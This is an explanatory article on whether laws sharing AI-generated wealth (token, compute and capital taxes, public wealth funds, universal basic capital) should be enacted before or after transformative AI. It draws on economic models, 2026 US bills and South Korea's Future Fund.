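# Laws for sharing the wealth created by AI: before or after transformative AI?

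## What these laws are and why their timing is disputed

Laws for sharing the wealth created by artificial intelligence (AI) move part of that wealth to the public, most of whom own little or none of the technology. A law counts as a sharing law if it taxes AI companies or the things they sell, takes shares in the companies on the public's behalf, or requires whoever profits to pass on some of the profit. Members of the US Congress introduced several in 2026, and that December South Korea's legislature voted to put tax receipts from the AI chip boom into a public fund.

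Politicians disagree about when such laws should take effect, as well as about rates and fairness. AI companies attract enormous investment, but most people still live on wages, so a sharing law in force today would raise far less than the same law in an economy where AI did most of the work. But if a legislature waits for that economy, the owners of AI may by then be too rich and well connected to tax.

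### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, chiefly by doing most of the work that people now do for pay. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes an older definition by Holden Karnofsky, a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution", and adds a stricter test, that unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. The difference between these definitions matters for timing because AI could spend years doing some jobs entirely and others hardly at all. Growiec and colleagues write that the transformation has not happened yet, and that AI's economic effects outside narrow uses such as coding have so far disappointed.

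Economists divide a country's total income into a labor share, which people receive as wages, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, software, land and companies. The split matters because capital is spread much less evenly than work. Growiec and colleagues write that "everyone has exactly one brain", whereas a person can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. They put the US Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), at 0.42 for income before taxes and transfers, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded stock. If AI moves income from the labor share to the capital share, more of it will go to the people who own the most stock.

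A tax base is what a government taxes, such as wages, profits, spending or wealth. A tax on wages brings in less when wages fall, whatever happens to the rest of the economy.

### Taxes, public stakes and benefit-sharing rules

In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill that would place an excise tax on AI tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes and that companies count to bill their customers. The revenue would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (Roll Call, 2026) describes another proposal, which would tax the energy that data centers use. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options by who would pay: data center operators, chip importers, data brokers,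 AI companies and their business customers, or employers who automate.

A government with a public stake in a company owns part of it and receives a share of whatever the company pays its shareholders. The United Kingdom launched a £500 million venture fund in 2026 that invests in domestic AI start-ups. States that hold such assets for their citizens usually do so through a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a far larger one that would hold half the shares of the largest American AI companies. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that these shares would be worth about $7 trillion and that the first annual dividend would pay each American about $1,000.

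A benefit-sharing rule is a legal or contractual duty to pass on part of a gain to people who do not own its source. Examples in AI are scarce, and the nearest comes from trade policy. According to PYMNTS's *Congress Weighs Public Stake in AI's Potential Wealth Boom*, the US government has negotiated agreements under which companies share revenue with it in exchange for permission to export. The companies agreed because they needed that permission. Unlike the power to tax, this leverage lasts only while companies need something the government controls.

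The categories overlap. Ramzanali counts public ownership among the ways to tax AI, and Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, call a tax the best way to secure the public's standing "as a co-owner of AI". A 20% tax on distributed profits and a 20% shareholding can bring in similar sums. Growiec and colleagues argue that in a fully automated economy, a tax that took all capital income and split it equally would leave people with the same incomes as equal ownership of the capital. But under the tax, a small group would still hold the assets and would have a strong incentive to hide them, move them abroad or lobby for smaller payments, so the results of the two laws may differ ten years later even if they are similar at first.

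All of these are ways of raising money. Paying it out is a separate decision, and the best-known proposals for AI, including universal basic income (regular cash payments by the state to everyone), often leave out how the money would be raised. Growiec and colleagues point out that an equal payment to everyone does not change the spread of incomes, measured by their variance. Any change in the spread depends on where the money comes from.

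Suppose the state gives 10 each to a worker who earns 20 and an owner who earns 180. If it borrows the money, the gap between them stays at 160. If it taxes the owner 20, the gap falls to 140. If it taxes the worker's wages 20, the gap grows to 180. The effect also depends on how the state uses the money. In the same paper, a tax on capital narrows the income gap less when the proceeds subsidize wages than when everyone gets an equal share, and it widens the gap when the proceeds subsidize AI.

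### Why the date is a problem

Much of the argument for regulating AI early concerns harms that a government cannot undo. For example, a law might require a company to test a model, before release, for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. If the law passes after the company has published the model and people have copied it, the test can no longer keep the model from them.

A sharing law differs from a safety rule because profits are earned year by year. A legislature that passes a profits tax in 2034 can still tax the profits of 2035, though it will have missed the earlier years, when there was less to collect. So the reasons for passing safety rules early don't by themselves justify passing a sharing law early.

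The case for passing these laws before transformative AI needs its own argument, and the usual one is political. Growth from AI would create more wealth to share, but it would also give opponents of sharing laws more money to spend on campaigns, lawyers and relocation. Capital moves across borders far more easily than workers do, and people whose labor no employer needs can't gain leverage by threatening to strike. A sharing law may therefore be hardest to pass when it would be most valuable. It is unclear how much harder it would be, since owners of capital oppose such laws at every stage, even early on.

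Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "enacting a law", which runs together four steps that need not happen at the same time.

- Claiming ownership. The state acquires shares, or a right to a portion of future profits. This looks like the step with the earliest deadline, because a claim on a young company costs less than one on a giant, and because existing shareholders can go to court.
- Building the machinery to measure and collect. Someone has to define an AI company, write the reporting rules and hire the inspectors. Some bases are easy: electricity already runs through meters. AI services are harder, because their sellers can manipulate the price. A company could, for instance, sell AI cheaply to its own subsidiary and take the profit there.
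- Setting rates. Growiec and colleagues suspect that the AI industry still charges strategically low prices in order to grow quickly. If so, today's earnings are a poor guide to a sensible rate, and this step gains from delay.
- Paying out. Payments need money behind them, though people who lose their jobs early can't wait for the whole economy to change. The formula matters as well as the date. A basic income fixed in dollars would soon mean little in a fast-growing economy unless the law tied it to total output or to income from capital.

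Under Casar's bill, Congress would enact the token tax now, but the tax would not take effect until AI causes mass unemployment.

There are three main positions on when to pass these laws. The first is to pass them before the gains arrive, while AI companies are still too weak to block them. The second is to wait until the gains appear, since nobody yet knows who will receive them or in what form. The third is to agree now on payments that fall due only if profits become huge. A person can consistently hold more than one of these positions, for instance by wanting the state to claim shares early but set tax rates later.

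### Where things stood in December 2026

In August, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reported that major American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Forecasts it cites for 2026 put AI investment above $1 trillion worldwide and close to $600 billion in the United States. One investment manager it cites expects about $7.5 trillion of additional spending from 2026 through 2030, roughly the yearly output of Japan and France together. A profits tax can't raise revenue from this spending until it earns a profit.

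Share prices have risen ahead of earnings. Eight companies with large AI businesses, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. In August, American shares were expensive relative to profits by historical standards. The Congressional Research Service compares this with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom, all of which ended in a fall in prices. A government that bought its stake near the peak would lose money in any later fall.

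The same note found no evidence, as of July 2026, of widespread disruption from AI in the labor market. AI has already made shareholders much richer on paper, but the loss of wages that many of the proposals are meant to address has not shown up in the statistics.

Congress has passed none of the American bills. Sanders announced his in June and Casar followed in August. In late September Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act. It would require the companies that benefit most from AI to invest in workers through a federal trust fund, according to Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). President Trump has reportedly talked with the industry about government stakes in AI companies, but had released no details by July. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published frameworks that favor broadly shared prosperity, but that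 phrase commits them to very little.

Governments already own stakes in AI and chip companies. The US Commerce Department has invested in Intel, and Chinese state venture funds have backed AI companies for more than a decade. These stakes serve industrial policy and national security. The British fund, for example, exists to support start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI, not to pay citizens a dividend.

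In South Korea, proposals to share AI wealth came after the gains. Demand for AI chips brought Samsung and SK Hynix huge profits, which sharply increased tax revenue. In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, proposed returning part of this revenue to the population as a "national dividend", modeled on Norway's oil fund. Markets fell, and the president's office said that Kim was speaking personally, according to AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing*. In August 이해민, a member of the National Assembly, introduced a separate bill to charge companies that replace people with AI, according to *AI로 사람 대신하면 ‘분담금’ 낸다…이해민, AI 전환 법안 발의* (2026) in the business daily 이데일리.

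On December 2, the National Assembly passed a Future Fund of 201.5 trillion won (about $150 billion). Most of the money is what the government calls windfall revenue, which The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026) defines as tax receipts above their long-term trend because of a structural change in the economy or a large swing such as an industrial boom. The main opposition party wanted to repay government debt instead. It won a legal basis for using the fund's surplus to repay debt, and a cut from 30% to 20% in the limit on how far the government can adjust the fund's spending without parliament, as The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) reports. The parties had agreed on the budget, but the vote on the fund's own law was still divided, with 158 in favor and 95 against, according to 이데일리's *[속보]미래대응기금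 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (2026).

The fund is a sharing law only in a loose sense, because it imposes no new charge. South Korea already taxed company profits, with rates in force and a tax office to collect the money, so it only had to decide where the money should go. The fund is a fair example of a country acting after the gains appeared, but a weak one for places that would first have to create the tax and a way to collect it.

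The fund also doesn't pay Kim's dividend. About 39 trillion won goes to programs for young people, new industries, the regions and education, and 129.2 trillion stays in reserve for later investment and for years when revenue falls. Those years may come soon. In *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*, the reporter 임 (2026) cites a forecast by the National Assembly's budget office that receipts will exceed their trend in 2027 and 2028 but not in 2029 or 2030, while programs such as support for the young will need money every year.

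## Why the same law yields more as AI replaces labor

South Korea's windfall came from taxes it already had. If AI comes to do most paid work, an ordinary tax on profits could bring in far more.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year with a labor share of 60%, so workers get 60 and owners of capital get 40. Automation then raises output to 1,000 and lowers the labor share to 10%, so workers get 100 and owners get 900. Each percentage point of tax on capital income would raise 0.4 before the change and 9 after it, while each point on wages would raise 0.6 before and 1 after.

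Most of that jump comes from growth. Capital income rises 22.5-fold because the economy grows 10-fold and capital's share of income grows 2.25-fold. A flat tax on all income would collect ten times as much whoever received the income. The shift from wages to capital matters because it determines which taxes keep up with the economy. Revenue from the wage tax rises by two thirds but falls from 0.6% of output to 0.1%, so a government that relied on wage taxes would control a much smaller share of the economy.

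Workers in the example earn more in total than before, even though their share collapses. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) proves that this can happen in a competitive economy where doubling every input doubles output. Wages in such an economy peak at a particular labor share, and as long as the labor share is above that level, more automation raises wages while lowering workers' share of output. So a government may need to raise revenue from sources other than wages even if nobody's pay has dropped.

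### Substitutes and complements

Automation doesn't always lower the labor share. Machines have taken over one job after another since the industrial revolution, yet capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. The outcome depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, capital and labor are substitutes, and adding capital raises capital's share of income. When it is below 1, they are complements, and adding capital lowers capital's share because extra machines are of little use without more workers to run them.

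In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel apply this distinction to AI. Their essay responds to the French economist Thomas Piketty. In 2013 Piketty argued that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so without strong redistribution, inequality keeps growing from one generation to the next until a war or some other shock interrupts it.

Trammell and Patel think this is wrong about the past. When the rich accumulate capital faster than the workforce grows, each machine earns its owner less, and each worker earns more because they have more equipment. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to the owners of oases in a desert. An owner who digs a new well earns more, but if all of them dig until the desert is a swamp, water gets so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else gains.

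The evidence cited for low substitutability between capital and labor is fairly strong. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports it, at least for the United States. Among countries at the technological frontier, capital tends to receive a smaller share of income in those with more capital per worker. And if machines could already replace labor freely, capital could multiply by itself and each new technology would permanently speed up growth, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries. Piketty's main evidence against low substitutability was that Britain and France had relatively little capital in the mid-20th century, yet capital's share of income dipped, when low substitutability implies it should have risen. But both countries regulated capital unusually heavily in that period, and the pattern reverses in a later study that leaves out housing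 and corrects for depreciation.

An automated future would differ because robots could make up for any shortage of workers. An extra machine would then stay useful no matter how many machines already existed, and capital's share of income would rise toward 100%. On this view, Piketty described an economy that did not yet exist.

### Who would receive the income

The essay is also the source of the American Gini coefficients that Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka use: 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for public stock. The essay's first version gave 0.83 for wealth, based on a UBS report that the bank has since taken offline. Trammell and Patel found no published figure for stock, so they calculated one from the distribution of ownership. The richest 1% of households own 54% of stock, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%. As of 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock.

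If everyone's wealth consisted of the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the figure for income inequality to about 0.75, the figure for wealth inequality. But the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, and advances in robotics would not raise the value of a cheap house in Kansas City. Companies would gain, especially young AI companies that ordinary savers can't invest in. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has already grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle near 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising beyond 0.95 because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

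A tax on capital income would then have a huge base that belonged to few people, which would make it effective at narrowing incomes.

### Taxing capital, and the replies

Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide. They admit that it would slow growth more than a capital tax does today, because an automated economy grows by saving and building more machines. They would accept slower growth because they see almost no other way to contain inequality. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. About half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to live long enough to spend, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would. Land and other natural resources can't be moved to avoid a tax, but they earn only about 5% of world income, which limits how much a tax on them can raise.

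Tax competition worries them most. Capital already moves more easily than workers, because people care more about where they live than about where their money is, and automation would make capital move faster. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money into the other. With a 5% annual return, the low-tax country would hold twice as much after about a decade. With a 100% return, this would take one year. Robot factories would need no local workforce, so they could move to almost any empty place, perhaps even to international waters or outer space, where no government could tax them. Today's tax havens have small economies, so larger countries can threaten them, as the United States did in 2010 to end Swiss bank secrecy. But a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

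Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts both the forecast and the remedy. For labor's share to approach zero, either people must have no advantage in any task, or capital must keep earning enough to attract new saving, however much capital already exists. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, new machines must earn 33% a year indefinitely. Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share could rise to 60% or 70% and stay there.

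In that case, according to Albrecht, workers would end up paying the tax. Suppose savers refuse to invest for less than 4% a year after tax. With a 20% tax on capital income, a machine must earn 5% before tax, so nobody builds machines that would earn 4.5%. Workers then have less equipment and their wages fall. A worldwide tax doesn't solve this, because savers can still respond by saving less. The objection is strongest during the transition, while people still depend on wages. Once wages hardly matter, the main drawback of the tax is slower growth.

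Other critics accept the arithmetic but reject the assumptions behind it. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, points out that the essay assumes, without saying so, that people rather than AI systems will own the capital, that property rights will survive, and that governments will still be able to collect taxes. Zvi thinks that if all this holds, a very small tax could support everyone in comfort, and sees no great harm in some people owning vastly more than others unless they turn their wealth into power. Zvi also strongly opposes taxing wealth now, arguing that California's proposed billionaire tax would drive technology companies out of the state.

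In a reply that Zvi reports, Tom Holden favors taxing consumption because he thinks inequality in consumption is the kind that matters. Trammell and Patel partly agree in a note added in January 2026. In a fully automated economy, a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would discourage neither saving nor spending. But it would let ownership keep concentrating, and they want to spread power as well as income. So the choice between the two taxes depends partly on whether the aim is to support living standards or to stop a few owners from controlling the economy.

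### Which taxes keep working

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) favor the consumption tax as long as people do most of the consuming. They divide the future into two stages. In the first, human work loses its economic importance, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of output for their own purposes, or their owners are so rich that they reinvest nearly everything.

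| | Taxes on labor income | Taxes on consumption | Taxes on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current economy | Main role | Supporting role | Supporting role |
| Stage 1: little human work | Irrelevant | Main role | Supporting role |
| Stage 2: AI systems use much of the output | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main role |

As labor's share of output shrinks, even the best possible labor tax rate yields little relative to output. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is *s* / (1 + *εs*), where *s* is the labor share and *ε* measures how strongly people cut back their work when take-home pay falls. With *ε* at an illustrative 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the labor share is 60%, but 9.5% when it is 10%, and collecting that 9.5% would take a wage tax of 95%. All U.S. taxes now total about 25% of output. Korinek and Lockwood note that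 wage taxes could still raise more dollars than today if output grew enough, but the money would do less and less to narrow the gap between workers and owners.

A consumption tax lasts longer because it applies to all spending, whatever the source of the money. If a 25% sales tax raises all prices by a quarter, each dollar buys 20% less. Korinek and Lockwood prove that such a tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on the wealth people already hold. A constant rate doesn't discourage saving, since people pay the same rate whenever they spend. Evasion and black markets limit how high the rate can go, and if those limits leave revenue too low, a tax on capital can make up some of the shortfall. Raising all current American tax revenue from consumption would take a rate of about 37.5%.

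Taxing ordinary returns to capital has different effects from taxing rents. The ordinary return is what investors need to earn before they will build a machine, so taxing it means fewer machines. A rent is anything above that, such as the extra profit of a monopoly or the income from bare land. A government can tax rents heavily without discouraging investment if it can identify them. Identifying them is hard in AI, where a huge profit may be partly a reward for taking a huge risk.

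From this they derive verdicts on the popular AI taxes.

- Robot and compute taxes fall on machines, so in stage 1 they discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood would keep them mainly for stage 2, when a government has to tax the AI systems' capital directly.
- Token taxes suit stage 1 if only final consumers pay them. A household would pay tax on its chatbot subscription, and a company that uses the same model to design engines would not. Existing sales taxes and value-added taxes could handle the collection.
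- The same goes for services. They would tax the fee for a robot that cleans someone's home, and leave the robot itself untaxed.

Korinek and Lockwood list public wealth funds and universal basic capital, which gives every citizen assets such as company shares, as preparation for stage 1. They also include the windfall clause, a company's promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. In the January draft they called such early steps "preferable to reactive crisis response", but in the later version they only examine them as an alternative.

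### Why universal basic capital comes out ahead

Growiec and colleagues are more critical of token taxes and more favorable to compute taxes. In their model, production needs both physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and instructions, which come from people or AI. Neither is much use without the other. Today human instructions are scarce, so people earn a large part of the income. After transformative AI, software can supply all the instructions, and companies can copy it onto whatever hardware exists. Hardware then becomes the scarce input, and its share of income rises toward 100%, while the shares of human work and AI software shrink toward zero.

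A token tax is a tax on the software. At first it would reduce income inequality even more than a capital tax would, because fewer people own AI than own capital in general. Software's share of the economy may also rise sharply until hardware runs short. After that, the tax base shrinks relative to the economy. This complicates Representative Casar's bill, under which the token tax starts only once AI has caused mass unemployment. The tax might start when its base is near its peak or well past it, depending on how quickly hardware becomes the bottleneck.

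Taxes on capital and compute keep their base in this model, and so does universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital, partly because a tax leaves a small group owning the assets, with an incentive to evade the tax and lobby against it. Payments from universal basic capital would also grow with the capital stock without any indexing formula. But ownership would concentrate again if people could sell their stakes or buy other people's. A basic income funded by capital taxes comes close to universal basic capital if the law ties the payments to capital income. Growiec and colleagues also discuss a proposal to sell permits for building compute and robots, which would be harder to evade because companies would have to pay before they built anything.

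The two papers disagree less than their rankings suggest. Growiec and colleagues study where income ends up and who gets it. They deliberately leave out how savers respond, so even a 100% tax on capital income doesn't reduce saving in their model. Korinek and Lockwood include that effect, which is why they would wait longer to tax compute. Neither paper gives start dates for the stages it describes.

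### If some human work stays scarce

All these results depend on human work no longer being a bottleneck. When Growiec and colleagues assume instead that some essential tasks still need people, workers move into those tasks and earn high wages. Capital's share levels off well below 100%, AI's share declines, and inequality rises for a while, then gradually falls back toward its old level.

People spend less on things that become very cheap. For example, the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, as Patel noted in a 2026 conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas. If AI made most goods that cheap, people might spend most of their money on whatever still required a person.

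In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell considers consumers who can get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human-made ones, with each extra good of either kind adding less than the one before. With one unit of each good per person, consumers spend about 9% of their money on human work. If the supply of machine-made goods grows fivefold while the supply of human work stays the same, that share rises to about 52%, and if it grows tenfold, to almost 99%. (The percentages follow from the essay's formula for satisfaction, 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is machine-made goods and L is human work.) So even a mild taste for human work could keep the labor share high, if people tire of everything else fast enough.

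Imas believes the taste for human work is real and covers more than concerts and ballet. A patient might accept AI doing all of a doctor's paperwork but still pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a person. In one of Imas's experiments, people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print if a person had made it, but their bids for the human-made print dropped sharply when they heard there would be 500 copies. The number of copies made no difference to their bids for the AI-made print. The premium seems to depend on a feeling of personal connection, which would be hard to sustain across a large part of the economy.

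Trammell doubts that human work will keep its share in the long run. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches, and armies and litigants keep trying to outspend each other, so their spending has no natural limit. New inventions also give people new things to want. In the conversation with Patel, Trammell imagined a medieval Mongolian economist who overlooks this and predicts that automation will glut the market for horses and yogurt and leave everyone spending their money on singers. Human services also take up the customer's time, and few people would give up an evening of far better machine-made entertainment to sit through a mediocre play, even a free one. For now, wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of American output.

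Nobody can settle this with current data. Imas complains that economists don't know how demand for most services responds to price, or what premium people would pay to keep a human involved, and declines to make a forecast. Timing also matters, because human bottlenecks could last for decades and then disappear.

The years in between could be hard on workers even if bottlenecks favor them later. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that automation helps workers only if AI vastly outperforms them. If software does a job for 95 that a worker did for 100, the employer saves 5 and the worker loses 100. Trammell considers this possible but unlikely to last, since AI that could replace whole professions would probably also make the economy grow fast.

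In the invented example, revenue depends heavily on labor's share of output and on how much output grows. If output rises to 1,000 and labor keeps 30% of it, close to what Albrecht finds plausible, a one-point tax on capital income raises 7, not far below the original 9. If labor keeps its full 60%, the same tax raises 4 and a one-point tax on wages raises 6, so existing income taxes would capture much of the gain without any new law. If scarce human work also holds back growth, so that output only doubles, a one-point tax on capital income raises 0.8.

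## The case for legislating before wealth concentrates

An automated economy would give governments far more to tax, but a legislature would still have to pass a tax. People who want sharing laws passed before transformative AI arrives doubt that a legislature could do so afterward, because they think the public would by then have lost the power to demand it.

At present much of that power comes from work. Taxes on employment brought in just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* Both governments therefore lose money when people are too sick or too poorly educated to earn. Employers need workers, who can refuse to work. American dockworkers who went on strike for a ban on automated cranes, gates and trucks didn't get it, but they won protections against fully automated equipment. In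 2023, Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting after nearly five months of strikes. Rulers also need soldiers and police who will follow orders.

If AI and robots did all of this work, a strike would cost employers nothing and a sick population would cost the treasury nothing. The owners of AI could easily afford to share, but nobody could force them to. Some might share anyway, but the argument assumes only that too few would, perhaps because companies and countries that gave money away would fall behind rivals that spent it on more AI. So the public should secure its share while governments and employers still need people.

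### Why a promise would not be enough

AI companies could reply that there is no hurry, since they can promise to share later. The best-known formal argument against relying on such promises comes from Acemoglu and Robinson (2000). In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, they asked why rich elites in the 19th century gave the vote to poorer people who would then use it to tax them. They argue that the elites feared revolution, and that a promise of money wouldn't have prevented one because everybody could see that the elites might stop paying once the danger had passed.

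In their model, a rich minority holds power, and the poor only occasionally have a chance of overthrowing it. When they do, the elite can either keep power by paying the poor for as long as the danger lasts, or extend the vote, after which the poor majority sets the tax every year.

Invented numbers that fit the model's equations can illustrate when the elite gives way. Suppose 100 people produce 1,000 a year, with 90 poor people earning 5 each and 10 rich people earning 55 each. The highest workable tax is 40%, because above that rate owners would move their capital into less productive uses that the state can't tax. A 40% tax with the proceeds split equally would leave each poor person with 7 and each rich person with 37. A revolution would destroy 46% of the capital, and the 90 poor people would share the remaining output of 540 a year, or 6 each, from then on.

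The poor therefore prefer the vote (7) to revolution (6), and revolution to carrying on as before (5). With temporary payments they would get 7 in years when they could revolt and 5 in all other years. Let *q* be the chance that revolt is possible in any given year, and suppose people value income a year away at 90% of income today. In a year of danger, the elite's promise is then worth the same as a steady income of

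7 − 1.8 × (1 − *q*).

If revolt is possible one year in two, the promise is worth 6.1, slightly more than revolution, so the elite can keep power by paying whenever it has to. If revolt is possible one year in twenty, the promise is worth 5.29, and the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. The elite grants it, because 37 each is better than losing everything. The promise no longer prevents revolt when *q* falls below about 0.44.

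So the elite gives up power when the threat of revolution is serious but rare, as long as democracy offers the poor more than revolting would. People who can constantly threaten revolt may get money but not power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state in the 19th century without becoming a full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

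*Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) later revised the formal result. With the numbers above, the elite can sometimes put off extending the vote if revolt is possible in more than about 7% of years, because poor people who expect to win the vote at the next opportunity might accept a single year's payment now. The elite can't do this when threats are rarer, such as one year in twenty.

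Now suppose AI is about to end the threat for good, for example because robots will soon do the work of the police. If the poor know that this is their last chance, they will value a promise at 5.2, which is one year at 7 followed by 5 forever. They should hold out for something permanent, and they can still get it. A year later they have no threat left, so they stay at 5 however rich the elite becomes. This is the simplest form of the case for legislating first, and it depends on people noticing in time that their leverage is about to disappear.

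The British record fits the theory fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform of 1832, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots in Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867, which raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, and the Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. But the First World War also pushed up taxes, and Acemoglu and Robinson credit part of the fall in inequality to a growing number of skilled workers. They accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also helped to extend the vote, especially to women.

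The theory is harder to apply to a country that is already a democracy. Taken literally, the model implies that such a country can wait, because the majority can vote for the 40% tax whenever the gains arrive. There is a case for hurrying only if we also assume that AI would weaken the vote or make capital harder to tax. If owners in the example who hide their capital from the tax office could keep 80% of its output instead of 60%, the highest workable tax would fall from 40% to 20%, and the vote would be worth 6 to a poor person instead of 7.

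In their model, Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that nobody can take the vote back. They argue that excluding people becomes difficult once they have formed parties. But France, one of their own cases, introduced universal male suffrage in 1849 and took the vote from 2.8 million men a year later. In 1851, Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup.

Any later majority can repeal an ordinary tax law, so it is easier to undo than the right to vote. In the model, such a law seems closer to the elite's promise than to the vote.

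### When the powerful stop needing workers

Drago and Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares a future AI economy to today's oil and mining states. A government funded by oil gains little by educating its people, because it doesn't need their taxes. The series gives the example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but where about 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

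Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil states still need people to run the wells, the army and the ministries, and they have a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. A government with sufficiently capable AI would have neither reason to invest in its people. Drago and Laine use the same reasoning to answer the common claim that people will always want human teachers. A state that gains nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to pay for schools, and parents without wages can't pay for human teachers even if they want them.

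Laine adds that the rich can't simply buy success today, because the most talented workers are hard to identify and often care about something other than pay. This is one reason start-ups can beat companies with far more money. But a good AI worker can be copied onto as many chips as its owner can afford. Newcomers would then lose their usual way of overtaking the rich, and whoever owned the most capital at the time of the transition might stay on top. Laine also cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality in which large reductions came from war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and almost never from deliberate policy. If that history is a good guide, it is a reason to doubt early sharing laws as well as late ones.

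Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that the owner of enough AI and robots might need nobody else. Even a feudal lord needed peasants, a blacksmith and someone to keep the accounts, and owed them protection in return. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the state taxes the factory's profits, its workers' wages and the family's spending. If the family converted the factory to build robots, and the robots grew the family's food and cleaned their house, there would be no sales or wages left to tax. Carvalho concludes that such an elite would have no incentive to support a universal basic income.

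Unrest would not necessarily change its mind either. Carvalho cites research on China, where local governments responded to protests by buying facial-recognition systems, and the protests declined. Carvalho calls the scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome, and allows that AI could instead bring abundance and freedom.

Carvalho's argument for acting early, which doesn't depend on threats, is that people can agree on fair rules more easily while they don't know who will gain from AI, because anyone might need the protection. Once the winners know who they are, they have a reason to refuse. The argument is already weaker than in January 2025, because AI has since made the shareholders of a few companies much richer on paper. It still has some force because nobody knows which companies will keep those gains.

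In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang, who works at Anthropic, and Manning, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn of "no representation without taxation", reversing the old slogan. Taxpayers now have to be listened to because governments need their money. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax and everyone else received benefits, most citizens would be in a much weaker position to complain about the size of those benefits.

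### What they would enact now

Huang and Manning want predistribution, which means spreading assets and skills before they produce income. Their main precedent is the American GI Bill of 1944, which gave veterans access to education, home loans and business loans. Even a universal basic income could count as predistribution if it came early enough for people to invest the money in skills or technology. But Huang and Manning fear that legislators won't pass one until the labor market has collapsed, when recipients would have little power to keep the payments adequate.

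Their proposals include training in the use of AI, a guaranteed allocation of computing power for citizens, and a national wealth fund that holds shares in AI companies. Taxes or bonds could finance the fund, and companies could also hand over shares in return for having used publicly funded research. In another example, a trucking company gives up some equity in exchange for permission to run driverless trucks, and the drivers it replaces receive some of the shares. As with the US export agreements, the government would have to strike this deal while the company still needs permission.

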